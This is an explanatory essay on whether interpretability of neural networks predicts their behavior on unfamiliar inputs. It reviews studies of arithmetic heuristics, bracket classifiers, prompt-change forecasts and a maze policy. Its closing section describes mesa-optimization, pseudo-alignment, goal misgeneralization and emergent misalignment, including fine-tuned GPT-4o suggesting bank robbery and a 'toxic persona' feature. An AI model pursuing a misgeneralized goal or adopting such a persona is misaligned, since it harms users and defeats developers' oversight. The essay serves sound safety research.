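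*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) suggests an approach between simulating a network and giving a short account of it, which is to estimate the network's properties by reasoning formally about its structure. "Heuristic" in the title refers to mathematical arguments that fall short of proof. For instance, one might estimate how often a neuron fires from the average and spread of its inputs, without running the model on each input. This would not require an invariant mechanism, or even a compact explanation that a person could understand. But it is only a potential application of the paper's work, and the paper warns that conclusions about one set of inputs may not apply to another.

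### What stays the same in a bag

Even a bag of heuristics has parts that never change. Each neuron writes the same vector whenever it fires, and the model always adds the contributions together. In that sense, every bag contains an invariant mechanism. This only partly answers the argument, because every transformer has these fixed parts, whatever procedure it runs. Knowing about them doesn't help to predict the model's output on new inputs without some idea of which neurons will fire.

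More depends on the second step, the claim that each rule holds only in its own region. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that networks can extend a relation indefinitely far beyond their training data if they represent it exactly, and fail if they only approximate it. A simple example uses neurons that set negative numbers to zero. If $f$ is that operation, two neurons can compute the distance of any number from zero:

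$$|x| = f(x) + f(-x)$$

This holds for a million as well as for 5. But such neurons can only approximate $x^2$, using connected straight lines. If the lines meet the curve at every whole number from 0 to 10, the last one rises from 81 to 100 and then continues at the same slope. At $x = 20$, the approximation gives 290 instead of 400.

Checking whether the difference between two numbers is between 150 and 180 requires only straight lines, so a network can apply this rule far outside the region where researchers observed it if it represents the sizes of the new numbers in the same way. But a network that can represent a rule exactly may still fail to learn it in training, as the small transformers did with multiplication.

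Narrow rules can also cover new inputs by combining in new ways. Suppose a bag has ten rules for each of the three digits of an answer. These 30 rules can single out any of 1,000 answers, and researchers could check every rule without testing every answer. A lookup table would have to be checked entry by entry, because each entry is independent of the rest.

Othello may be an example of this on a larger scale. Beckmann and Queloz describe a test in which researchers withheld from training every game that began with one of the four opening moves, about a quarter of all possible games. The network still predicted legal moves in those games. If it used narrow rules like those researchers later found in Othello-GPT, the rules worked because the withheld games contained mostly the same small patterns of pieces as the training games.

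### Predicting failure

Predicting a model's answer is different from predicting whether the answer will be right. Llama3-8B gets 96% of the subtractions in the earlier study right, so anyone who can subtract can predict most of its answers without knowing how it works. An account of the mechanism becomes useful when it helps us identify which subtractions the model will get wrong.

Whether an answer is right depends on the margin between the correct answer $r^*$ and its closest competitor:

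$$m = \text{support}(r^*) - \max_{r \neq r^*} \text{support}(r)$$

The model is right when $m$ is positive. If the margin is large, a rough estimate of the support is enough to predict success.

Researchers who know a model's rules and where they fail could predict the kind of mistake it will make before seeing it make one. The invented bag from earlier had rules for the range from 150 to 180, a tens digit of 5, a last digit of 8 and even results. If researchers learned that the tens-digit rule stops working for numbers above 700, they should expect errors of 10 or 20 on 731 - 573, because 158, 168 and 178 would tie. If the last-digit rule stopped working instead, 158 would tie with 150, 152, 154 and 156, so they should expect small even errors.

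A short description of a heuristic can be enough to find a model's weaknesses. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to study AI models scientifically, cites research on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. These models did well on standard tests partly by relying on simple cues in the wording, and failed on tests that controlled for those cues. For example, a model that relied on shared words might accept that "the dog chased the cat" follows from "the cat chased the dog". Someone who knows this can write any number of new sentences on which the model should fail.

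Even with Block's machine, knowing the mechanism helps predict behavior beyond what has been observed. Someone who knew about the list would expect the conversation to break down after an hour, while someone who had only talked to the machine would expect it to continue sensibly.

Block's paper has another case of this kind, in which a man called Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Anyone who knew this method would predict that Jones would do badly against a single opponent, even though his games look like those of a genius.

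The evidence from a real bag of heuristics is weaker. Nikankin and colleagues traced Llama3-8B's errors to weak support for the correct answer, but they calculated that support from the neurons' activity on each problem. They therefore explained the errors after the fact rather than forecasting them from a list of rules. A fairer test would estimate the whole margin before running the model.

Researchers may also be able to detect that their account of a model no longer applies, even if they can't predict what the model will do instead. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* uses the term "mechanistic anomaly" for an input on which a network does well, but for a different reason than usual. If a model answered 731 - 573 correctly while its usual heuristic neurons were inactive, the correct answer would not be evidence that the known heuristics apply to that problem.

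### The range of an algorithm

A unified algorithm also has a limited range. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark describe how GPT-J adds numbers from 0 to 99 by representing them on a helix. Within that range, their account extends to numbers they did not use to build it. They fitted the circle of period 100 without any number ending in 3, and the model's representations of 3, 13 and so on up to 93 were still roughly where they should be on the circle, with 93 between 89 and 95.

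Along the direction in which GPT-J's number representations vary most, their position changes almost linearly up to 99, then jumps at 100. GPT-J reads every whole number up to 361 as a single token, including both 26 and 226, but a helix fitted to the numbers below 100 gives no reliable position for 226. The finding that GPT-J adds with the Clock algorithm is therefore not, on its own, evidence that the account covers 226 + 68.

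Different parts of one algorithm may have different ranges. The answers in the same study go up to 198, so the later layers have to handle some three-digit numbers. Many of the neurons that write the answers boost numbers in a pattern that repeats every 200, which may help the model separate answers below 100 from larger ones.

The small modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied has symbols only for the numbers from 0 to 112, so it can't take a problem outside that range as input. It solved problems within the range that were not in its training data, but every number appeared in some of its training problems. *Exactness at Inference* argues that a network can't apply a general rule to an item if it learns a separate set of values for each item and hasn't learned the values for that one. If researchers had left 57 out of every training problem, the network would have had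 no way to learn where 57 belongs on its circles.

A general mechanism can also stop controlling the output partway through a task. Beckmann and Queloz report that Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its internal board in the last few moves of a game. The researchers who found this suggested that simpler heuristics become good enough once few squares are left. An accurate account of how the network plays mid-game could therefore be wrong about how it plays at the end.

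### The version that survives

The argument does not hold for every bag of heuristics. Some narrow rules keep working beyond the inputs where researchers found them, and rules that don't can still combine to cover new inputs. Knowing where the rules stop working may also let researchers predict mistakes.

A weaker claim still holds. If researchers know a rule only from a record of when it responded, they have no good reason to predict what it will do outside the range of that record unless they have evidence that whatever the rule depends on stays the same there. This also applies to the Clock in GPT-J, for which the evidence covers only inputs up to 99.

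Researchers may have to check more in a bag of heuristics than in a unified algorithm. If a model runs a unified algorithm on one shared representation of numbers, and that representation breaks at 100, every step that uses it may fail there. In a bag whose rules the model learned separately, each of several thousand neurons might stop working at a different point. A bag whose neurons all read the same representation would be much closer to the unified algorithm, so what the rules read matters more than how narrow they are. Studies such as *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) test directly whether knowing how a network works internally improves predictions of its behavior.

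## Experiments that forecast behavior from a model's internals

Several experiments have tested whether knowledge of a network's internals improves predictions of its behavior. In the strictest tests, researchers examine the network only on familiar inputs, then predict what it will do on a new kind of input. In looser tests, they run the network on the new input and use its internal state to predict whether its answer is right. In both cases, the prediction has to be more accurate than one based on behavioral evidence alone, such as the network's past accuracy or the probability it gives to its answer.

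### A gap in a small adder

In an early example, Quirke and Barez (*Understanding Addition in Transformers*, 2023) reverse-engineered a small transformer that adds five-digit numbers. They ablated its attention heads one step at a time and recorded which digits of the answer went wrong. At each of the later steps, the errors were mainly in the digit the network was about to write. The network therefore works out each digit one step before writing it.

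In the recovered algorithm, the network adds the two digits in a column and then adds a carry from the columns just to the right. This works for most sums but can fail when a carry has to travel through a chain of columns that each add up to 9, as in 44,445 + 55,555. Random sums rarely contain long chains, so a network can have a very low average error and still get these sums wrong. Someone who knows the algorithm can write down sums that are likely to cause errors without searching for them.

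Behavioral tests can also find this weakness. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) reports that when other transformers added 20-digit numbers, which were longer than those in their training data, almost all their failures came on sums with at least three carries, two of them in a row. That analysis used only the networks' answers. A reverse-engineered algorithm also explains the errors, which helps researchers choose other sums to test.

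The forecast also applies only to networks with the same gap. Quirke and Neo (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained transformers with two or three layers, found that they failed on long chains of carries and borrows, and added more such problems to the training data. Most of the resulting networks solved over 99.999% of problems with 5 to 15 digits, and they could solve sums such as 555,555,555 + 444,444,448 = 1,000,000,003. The accurate networks among the 46 shared the same basic circuit. A forecast that they would fail on long carries, based on an earlier adder's failure, would have been wrong.

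### Brackets that fit two rules

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) made the strictest kind of forecast. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject sequences of up to 40 brackets. Two rules fit the training data equally well. The counting rule accepts any sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to match an earlier opening one. The table shows how these rules, and a cruder one based on the first symbol, classify four sequences.

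| Sequence | Where it appears | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First-symbol rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "(())()" | Training | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| "(()" | Training | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| "())(" | Test only | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| "))((" | Test only | Accept | Reject | Reject |

The networks had one to three layers, and the researchers varied the number of attention heads, the strength of weight decay, the starting weights and the order of the training data. Every network was right on at least 99% of new sequences of the familiar kind. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 sequences that had equal counts but were badly nested.

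The networks' results on these sequences varied widely. Sixty-six of the 270 networks accepted every sequence, as the counting rule requires, and 61 of those had only one layer. Another 28 rejected at least 90% of the sequences, but only three of these rejected all of them, as the nesting rule requires.

Twelve networks did neither, instead accepting every sequence that began with an opening bracket and rejecting the rest. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar sequences, because it wrongly accepts about half of those they should reject. All twelve had one layer and were trained without weight decay. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to suppress it on familiar sequences but not on others. Many other one-layer networks seemed to pass through the same stage, but none that were trained with weight decay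 were still in it when training ended.

The results from these twelve networks support the argument that an account that is faithful on familiar inputs may not predict behavior on new ones. The first-symbol rule had no detectable effect on familiar sequences, so an account could omit it and still explain everything the networks did there. The researchers discovered the rule only by testing the networks on the new sequences.

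### Forecasting the rule from attention

For the deeper networks, the researchers had more success. They looked at how attention heads responded to the depth of each position in a sequence, defined as

$$d(j) = o(j) - c(j)$$

where $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ count the opening and closing brackets up to position $j$. In "())(", the depth goes 1, 0, -1, 0. A sequence with equal counts is properly nested exactly when its depth never falls below zero, so a network that follows the nesting rule needs some way to notice negative depths.

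Some heads appeared to do this. At the end of the sequence, where the network produces its output, these heads paid more attention to every position with negative depth than to any other position, or less attention to every such position than to any other. The researchers called a head "hierarchical" if it did this on at least 80% of the sequences that contained both kinds of position. They identified these heads using only familiar sequences and expected networks that had one to follow the nesting rule on the new sequences.

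Networks with a hierarchical head were more likely to learn nesting. One-layer networks had no such heads and never learned it. Knowing whether a network had a hierarchical head also gave better predictions than knowing its design alone. The researchers compared networks with the same number of layers and the same weight decay. In every comparison where results varied widely, the median network without a hierarchical head scored at or below the bottom quartile of those with one.

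This improves on a forecast from familiar behavior, since all 270 networks were almost perfect on familiar sequences. But the forecast describes a tendency across many networks and doesn't specify which sequences a given network will reject. Anyone who thought of a sequence like "())(" could also have tested the networks on it directly. The method would be most useful for unfamiliar inputs that are hard to collect or that nobody has thought of, but only if researchers know which internal pattern to look for.

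### Heads that changed role

The hierarchical heads were better signs of the nesting rule than explanations of it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues found two main types. A negative-depth detector always attends most to positions with negative depth. A sign-matching head attends to those positions if the sequence ends at a negative depth, and to the other positions if it does not.

To test whether the networks needed these patterns, the researchers made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. Networks with negative-depth detectors then followed the nesting rule less well, which is consistent with the detectors helping to implement it. Networks with sign-matching heads followed the rule better. A sign-matching head is a good indicator that a network has learned nesting, even though it seems to hinder the network in applying the rule. The researchers suggest that these heads may be a side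 effect of learning the rule, or that they may malfunction on unfamiliar sequences.

On the new sequences, 25% of the sign-matching heads that the researchers had identified on familiar data also changed roles, becoming negative-depth detectors. An accurate description of what these heads did on familiar sequences would therefore have been wrong for the new ones. The forecast still held because it depended only on the network tracking depth in some way.

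The ablation results are a warning for much of interpretability research, because a component that seems unimportant on familiar data may matter on unfamiliar data. Flattening the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar sequences by only 0.5% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones. Across the networks, the two effects had a correlation of only 0.24. The researchers propose that backup circuits make up for the loss on familiar sequences but become unreliable on others.

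Similarly, a neuron that a model doesn't need for arithmetic on numbers up to 300 might still determine its answer to 731 - 573. However, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues studied small networks on a made-up task, and they acknowledge that larger models may depend less on individual heads and on random variation in training.

### Sound and faulty mechanisms together

Real language models also make mistakes with brackets, for example when they write code. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studied these mistakes in models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters and found that many attention heads and neurons each promote an answer independently. Some, called sound mechanisms, reliably promote the right number of closing brackets across a wide range of inputs. Others, called faulty mechanisms, are less reliable and promote wrong tokens. The model makes a mistake when the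 faulty mechanisms outweigh the sound ones.

A bag of heuristics should fail in roughly this way. A researcher who measured only the components that work correctly would expect the model to succeed.

The researchers used this finding to repair the models with RASteer, a method that strengthens the reliable components. It raised the accuracy of some models from 0% to around 100% on the bracket tasks without harming their general coding ability. A model that always fails can therefore contain nearly everything it needs to succeed, which would not be apparent from its answers alone. But the experiment shows the effect of changing a model. To forecast when an unchanged model will fail, researchers would need to estimate how strongly both kinds of component will influence the model's answers on new inputs.

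### Predicting whether an answer is right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, forecast whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly after a change in the prompt. They used five tasks:

- PriceTag asks whether an item's price lies between two limits.
- IOI (indirect object identification) asks for the right name in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".
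- RAVEL asks for facts.
- MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions.
- UnlearnHP tests whether the model follows instructions.

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, starts from a variable that the model is known to use when it answers correctly. In IOI, this variable records whether the answer is the first or the second name in the sentence. The researchers use prompts that the model answers correctly to find the part of its internal state that carries the variable. They then copy that part from a run on a new prompt into runs on the old prompts and check whether the answers change as expected.

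Suppose the model answers "Mary", the first name, to the sentence above. The researchers copy the variable into a run on "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Anna gave a ball to". The normal answer is Tom, but if the copied variable says "first", the model should now answer Anna. If it does, "Mary" probably came from the usual mechanism and is probably right. If it doesn't, something else may have produced "Mary", and the forecast is that the answer is less likely to be right. With $k$ old prompts, the score is

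$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the model's answer to old prompt $i$ after the copying and $y_i$ is the answer that the variable should produce. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise.

The second method, value probing, takes less compute. The researchers train a linear classifier to read the variable's value from the same part of the state. If the classifier is confident about the value on a new prompt, they predict that the model will answer correctly. If the state lies between two values, or far from all of them, they predict that the model will answer incorrectly.

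Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two common alternatives. One uses the model's confidence, meaning the probabilities it gives to the tokens of its answer. The other trains a linear probe on examples of right and wrong answers, usually on the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. They scored each method by AUC-ROC, the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

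On familiar prompts, knowing the mechanism helped only on some tasks. Counterfactual simulation beat confidence on IOI (0.999 against 0.935) and was also ahead on RAVEL. But the ordinary probe did better than counterfactual simulation on PriceTag (0.955 against 0.907) and UnlearnHP (0.940 against 0.919), and confidence was slightly ahead on MMLU.

The differences were larger when the researchers changed the prompts in ways that should not affect the answer but did lower the model's accuracy. The table shows six of the ten changes, with the best of the confidence scores for each.

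| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, different currency format | 96% to 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| IOI, different language | 98% to 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL, different language | 90% to 86% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| RAVEL, different examples in the prompt | 90% to 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
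| MMLU, distracting text | 65% to 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| UnlearnHP, different wording | 97% to 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes, and its average score was 13.84% higher than the earlier methods'. Value probing was much less consistent. On IOI in another language, it scored no better than the ordinary probe and well below the confidence method. Knowing which part of the state matters is therefore not always enough to forecast behavior. Checking that the part still had its usual effect on the answer helped more.

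The forecast relies on an invariant mechanism, a variable that plays the same role whether the prompt is in English or another language. But it doesn't require a unified algorithm at every level. A bag of heuristics could compute the variable, as long as the later parts of the model use it in the same way. For MMLU, which covers subjects from law to algebra, the researchers made useful forecasts using only the multiple-choice format that the questions share, even though they had little idea how the model works out the answers.

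When researchers take the expected value from the model's own answer, the method can miss cases where the model computes the wrong name position and then uses it normally. It can also reject a right answer that came from a backup mechanism. Some states in early layers strongly affected the answer but poorly predicted whether it was right. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these states easily whether or not it goes on to make a mistake.

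A greater limit for the extrapolation argument is that the model must process the new prompt before anyone can make a forecast. Counterfactual simulation then needs several more runs for each forecast. Such forecasts could help someone decide which answers to check, because making them does not require knowing the right answers, but they cannot identify the prompts on which the model will fail without first running it on them.

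Internal states can also be used to predict mistakes before the model has written anything. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) trained probes on models that solve artificial school mathematics problems step by step. The probes read which quantities a model treated as necessary and ready to compute next. Many mistakes occurred when the model's internal state represented a quantity as necessary or ready when it was not. Probes could detect some of these mistakes before the model wrote its first step. As with counterfactual simulation, the forecast comes after the model has read the problem.

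### Close comparisons of length

Sasaki and colleagues provide the best evidence that researchers can forecast the behavior of a bag of heuristics. Their formula for comparing lengths such as 110 cm and 1.2 m adds a term for the numbers to a term for the units, and they call the total the Quantity Margin. The models did well at these comparisons when the margin was far from zero and much less well when it was near zero, where the two quantities are nearly equal.

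To find out what drives the answers, Sasaki and colleagues measured how strongly each model preferred one quantity to the other by comparing the average log-probability it gave to the tokens of each possible answer. They used linear regression to predict this preference from different sets of cues, training on 20,000 comparisons and testing on 5,000 others. The table gives the share of variation explained ($R^2$) for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. In a close comparison, the margin is within 0.2 of zero, so the larger quantity is at most about 1.6 times the smaller.

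| Cues in the regression | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Exact margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both quantities on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Sizes of the differences in number and unit | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Which side has the larger number, and which the larger unit | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| All the heuristic cues | 0.886 | 0.687 |

The exact margin does fairly well across all comparisons because the correct rule and the crude cues usually agree. On close comparisons, it explains almost none of the variation, while the two crude cues explain about three-quarters.

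The reason is easiest to see when the two lengths have different units. If a length in centimeters nearly equals one in meters, the length in centimeters has the larger number, so the number cue and the unit cue always conflict. A regression on these cues alone must give the same forecast for "110 cm or 1.2 m" as for "130 cm or 1.2 m", although the right answers differ. If a model favors the larger unit in such conflicts, it will choose 1.2 m both times and get the second question wrong. Someone who knew how the model weighs the cues could predict this mistake on untested pairs. When both lengths have the same unit, the number cue gives the right answer, which may make some of the close cases easy to forecast.

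The comparison between 0.763 and 0.022 is somewhat unfair to the exact rule. A linear regression on the margin has to make nearly the same prediction for two small margins on opposite sides of zero, whereas a cue that records only direction can make very different ones. The regression on the sizes of the two differences scored only 0.063, even though the crude cues are based on the same differences. A fairer comparison would use a cue that records only which length is really larger. It would probably fit poorly too, given how often the model gets close comparisons wrong, but probably not as poorly as 0.022 suggests.

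The forecast also doesn't use the model's internals. Sasaki and colleagues fitted it to the model's answers and tested it on comparisons from the same distribution. It shows that a few narrow cues can predict a model's mistakes, including mistakes on individual questions, but not that researchers could have found those cues by examining the model's internals.

Separately, they found parts of the model's state that carry the difference in numbers and the difference in units, then replaced each with its value from another prompt. At layer 16, the model's answer matched the expected one in about 94% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Interventions based on other variables, such as each length on a common scale, worked less well. But the expected answer was calculated from the exact sum of the two differences, so the results support the claim that the model uses these differences more than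 the claim that it combines them crudely.

The pattern was similar in other models. In five base models, the two crude cues explained 35% to 44% of the variation on metric lengths that the exact margin did not explain. But the forecasts apply only to direct answers. When the researchers gave a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B the choice between 4.597 cm and 46.431 mm, it converted the first to 45.97 mm in writing and answered correctly.

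### What the forecasts added to behavior

The studies differ in what they had to beat and in how unfamiliar their test inputs were.

| Study | Basis of the forecast | Alternative without internals | How new the inputs were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quirke and Barez | An algorithm with a gap | Counting errors by type can also point to carries | Ordinary sums with rare chains of carries |
| Li, Kaufmann and colleagues | Attention patterns on familiar inputs | Accuracy on familiar inputs, which hardly differed between networks | Equal counts with bad nesting, absent from training |
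| Huang and colleagues | A variable with a stable role, checked on each new input | Confidence, usually less accurate after a change | The same tasks in another wording, language or format |
| Sasaki and colleagues | Crude cues fitted to the model's answers | The forecast is itself behavioral | New examples of the same kind |

Only the bracket and prompt-change studies showed that internal information improved on a behavioral forecast. In both, the useful information concerned something fairly general, either a way of tracking depth or a variable that many prompts share. This fits the idea that extrapolation needs something that stays the same, though that need not be the mechanism itself. In the bracket study, many of the heads that predicted the nesting rule worked against it.

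Sasaki and colleagues' forecast was more accurate than one based on a rival theory of how the model compares lengths, but this doesn't show that it would also beat a forecast based only on a record of where the model fails. The result counts against the strongest version of the extrapolation argument, because their cues predicted answers to questions outside the set used for fitting. However, those questions came from the same range of numbers and units, where a bag of heuristics is easiest to forecast.

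These forecasts all involved fairly familiar inputs. The bracket sequences were no longer than before, and the changed prompts still posed the same tasks. In a harder test, researchers would label neurons using numbers up to 300, then use those labels to predict a model's mistakes on numbers up to 1,000. They would compare these predictions with ones based on the model's past mistakes.

### A contest on olympiad problems

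The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to much stronger models. Entrants in this competition receive a difficult mathematics problem and a model that solved it, and must predict whether the model would also solve altered versions of the problem. The models come from the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a contest for AI systems that solve such problems.

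Mathematicians create the altered versions by writing a short program that computes the answer from the numbers in the problem. For example, one problem gives the three side lengths of a triangle and asks for the length of a segment inside it. The organizers can then change the side lengths and still know the right answer. They count a model's solution as fragile if the model fails on most of the altered versions. They planned to use 150 problems for training and 30 unpublished ones for testing, with at least eight models.

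Entrants may use a model's weights, its internal activity or its token probabilities, so the competition allows a comparison between methods that use internals and those that don't. Štefánik and colleagues tried two simple methods on an 8-billion-parameter model, in a test where guessing would be right half the time. A probe on the internal state at the last input token was right in 58% of cases, and a method based on the model's uncertainty while it wrote out its reasoning was right in 69%. These figures have spreads of about 8 and 10 percentage points, respectively, so the uncertainty method's lead is only suggestive. The probe is also much simpler than counterfactual simulation, which needs a variable that researchers have already identified. Researchers rarely have such a variable for olympiad problems.

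The website for the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* lists an entry deadline of October 25, 2026, and a workshop date of December 11.

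## What this means for claims about an AI system's goals

Developers also want to predict what an AI system will try to do in situations they haven't tested. Suppose an assistant has reported honestly on its work in every test so far. If a single internal goal, such as keeping its users informed, drives all its choices, researchers who found that goal could expect honest reports in a new job too. If the honesty instead comes from many tendencies, each specific to one kind of situation, "its goal is to keep users informed" may only summarize how the assistant behaved in the tests and, as with arithmetic, may not extrapolate to new cases.

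### An objective inside the network

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe how a network could come to have a single goal. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for the ones that score highest on an objective represented inside the system. One can write its choice as

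$$a^* = \arg\max_a U(a)$$

where $a$ ranges over the options and $U$ is the internal objective. Training is an optimizer in this sense, because it searches through possible weights. If it produces a network that runs a search of its own, Hubinger and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective. Programmers choose what training rewards, but they don't choose the mesa-objective, and the two may differ.

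Behavior alone can't establish that a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, because its designer did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "behavioral objective" for the goal that an ideal observer would infer from a system's actions. Even a bottle cap has one, but it may be only "score 1 for doing what the bottle cap does and 0 for anything else", which fits every past action but can't be used to predict new ones.

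A mesa-objective would be more useful for forecasting because the system computes its choices from it. Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimizer to keep pursuing its mesa-objective in new circumstances, even when that no longer serves the purpose of its training. They imagine a network that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Two objectives fit its training equally well:

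| Object | Where it appears | "Reach a door" | "Reach something red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red door | Training | 1 | 1 |
| Blue door | New mazes | 1 | 0 |
| Red object that is not a door | New mazes | 0 | 1 |

A network with the second objective would navigate the new mazes skillfully but head for the wrong things. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network pseudo-aligned.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" doesn't claim that every network is an optimizer. In its comparison with evolution, plants only carry out heuristics that natural selection has favored, while people also pursue their own goals and may decide not to have children. The paper assumes that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but it acknowledges that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one. Networks that play chess and Sokoban learn to plan, but this doesn't show that the same goal would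 direct their planning in every situation.

### Values that depend on context

According to shard theory, which Alex Turner and Quintin Pope set out in 2022, training strengthens the computations that produce rewarded actions, and these computations become active again in similar situations. Turner and Pope call such a computation a shard. For example, a baby who has enjoyed juice might first develop a shard that favors reaching for juice when it is in view. Shards can later influence elaborate plans, so they need not be as simple as the heuristics in arithmetic.

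As a simplified picture, the total support for an option $a$ in situation $x$ is

$$V(a, x) = \sum_i w_i(x)\, v_i(a)$$

where $v_i(a)$ is how strongly shard $i$ favors the option and $w_i(x)$ is how active the shard is. If the weights $w_i$ were the same in every situation, this sum would be a single fixed objective with several parts. A system can therefore value many things and still have a stable goal.

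The two theories lead to different predictions when the weights change with the situation. Someone could still call $V$ the system's objective, but predicting its choices would require knowing how active each shard will be in situations nobody has observed. Researchers face the same problem in predicting which heuristic neurons will fire on unfamiliar numbers.

### Cheese or corner

A network that solves mazes is a test case. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Hubinger proposed in 2019 training a network on a navigation task in which the location of the reward could become the goal. Langosco and colleagues later trained such networks to guide a mouse to cheese. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a study that Turner supervised, examined one with 3.5 million parameters.

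During this network's training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse went to it in some mazes and toward the top-right corner in others. In a few mazes, the mouse reached neither.

Mini and colleagues analyzed about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner split. Always predicting "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. A regression based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time, so it made over a third fewer errors. The distances were from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese in a straight line, and from the fork to the cheese along the path.

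Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the network's choice, even after they accounted for the number of steps. If two pieces of cheese are equally far to walk, the network is more likely to go for the one that is closer in a straight line. This is hard to explain with a single objective that rewards reaching either place and trades the cheese off against the length of the walk, because then only the number of steps should matter. It fits shard theory well, since nearby cheese seems to activate a tendency to approach it.

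The researchers also found 11 channels about halfway through the network that represent the location of the cheese. The network has 128 channels at that point, each a 16-by-16 grid of activity that corresponds to the layout of the maze. When the researchers replaced the 11 channels' activity with activity from a maze where the cheese was in a different place, the most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes.

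Changing just one of the 32,768 activations at that depth could redirect the mouse. The mouse then often ignored the real cheese and went to the place the edited value indicated.

So the network has an internal goal representation that researchers can find and edit, but this isn't enough to predict where the mouse will go. The edits worked less well for places far from the path to the corner, and the mouse sometimes ignored the edited location, as it does real cheese. Moving the cheese was more effective than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. The forecast that was right 82.4% of the time used only the layout of the mazes and the mouse's past choices. The internal analysis gave the researchers partial control, which Geiger and colleagues distinguish from the ability to predict new behavior.

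Other edits suggest that the mouse's tendencies to go to the cheese and to the corner are partly separate. Mini and colleagues recorded how the network's activity changed when they added cheese to a maze, then subtracted this difference during other runs, which made the mouse less likely to go to the cheese. Adding a similar difference for the corner made it more likely to go there, and when they combined the two edits, both effects appeared in full. But adding the cheese difference didn't make the mouse seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner difference didn't make it avoid the corner.

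### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, which they called emergent misalignment. This is evidence against the idea that a language model's conduct comes only from tendencies that each apply to one kind of situation. If it did, training the model to write insecure code should mainly affect its code.

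*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports the same effect from fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model fine-tuned on bad advice about cars gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice did not have this effect.

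The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers. This gives a model only a score for each answer, which is far less information than written examples provide. Wang and colleagues suggest that training can produce broad misalignment so easily because the model already has a representation of misalignment.

To find that representation, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into features like those traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku. From 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 whose activity had risen after fine-tuning on bad answers. They then steered the model with each feature by changing its internal state $h$ to

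$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

where $d$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They narrowed the list to ten features for which a positive $\alpha$ made the original GPT-4o misaligned and a negative $\alpha$ made the misaligned models behave better. The most powerful one responds to the speech of morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature.

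One proposal is that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text. Bad advice is more likely to come from a nasty character, so fine-tuning on examples of bad advice can strengthen that character and bring out its other habits. Some reasoning models rewarded for wrong answers referred to personas such as a "bad boy" in their written reasoning.

The feature's activity was also already rising when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared with 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. This is better evidence than the maze study that internal measurements can help forecast behavior, because the measurement detected a change that the behavioral test missed. But the researchers already knew what kind of misbehavior to look for, and they acknowledge that it was easy to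 detect.

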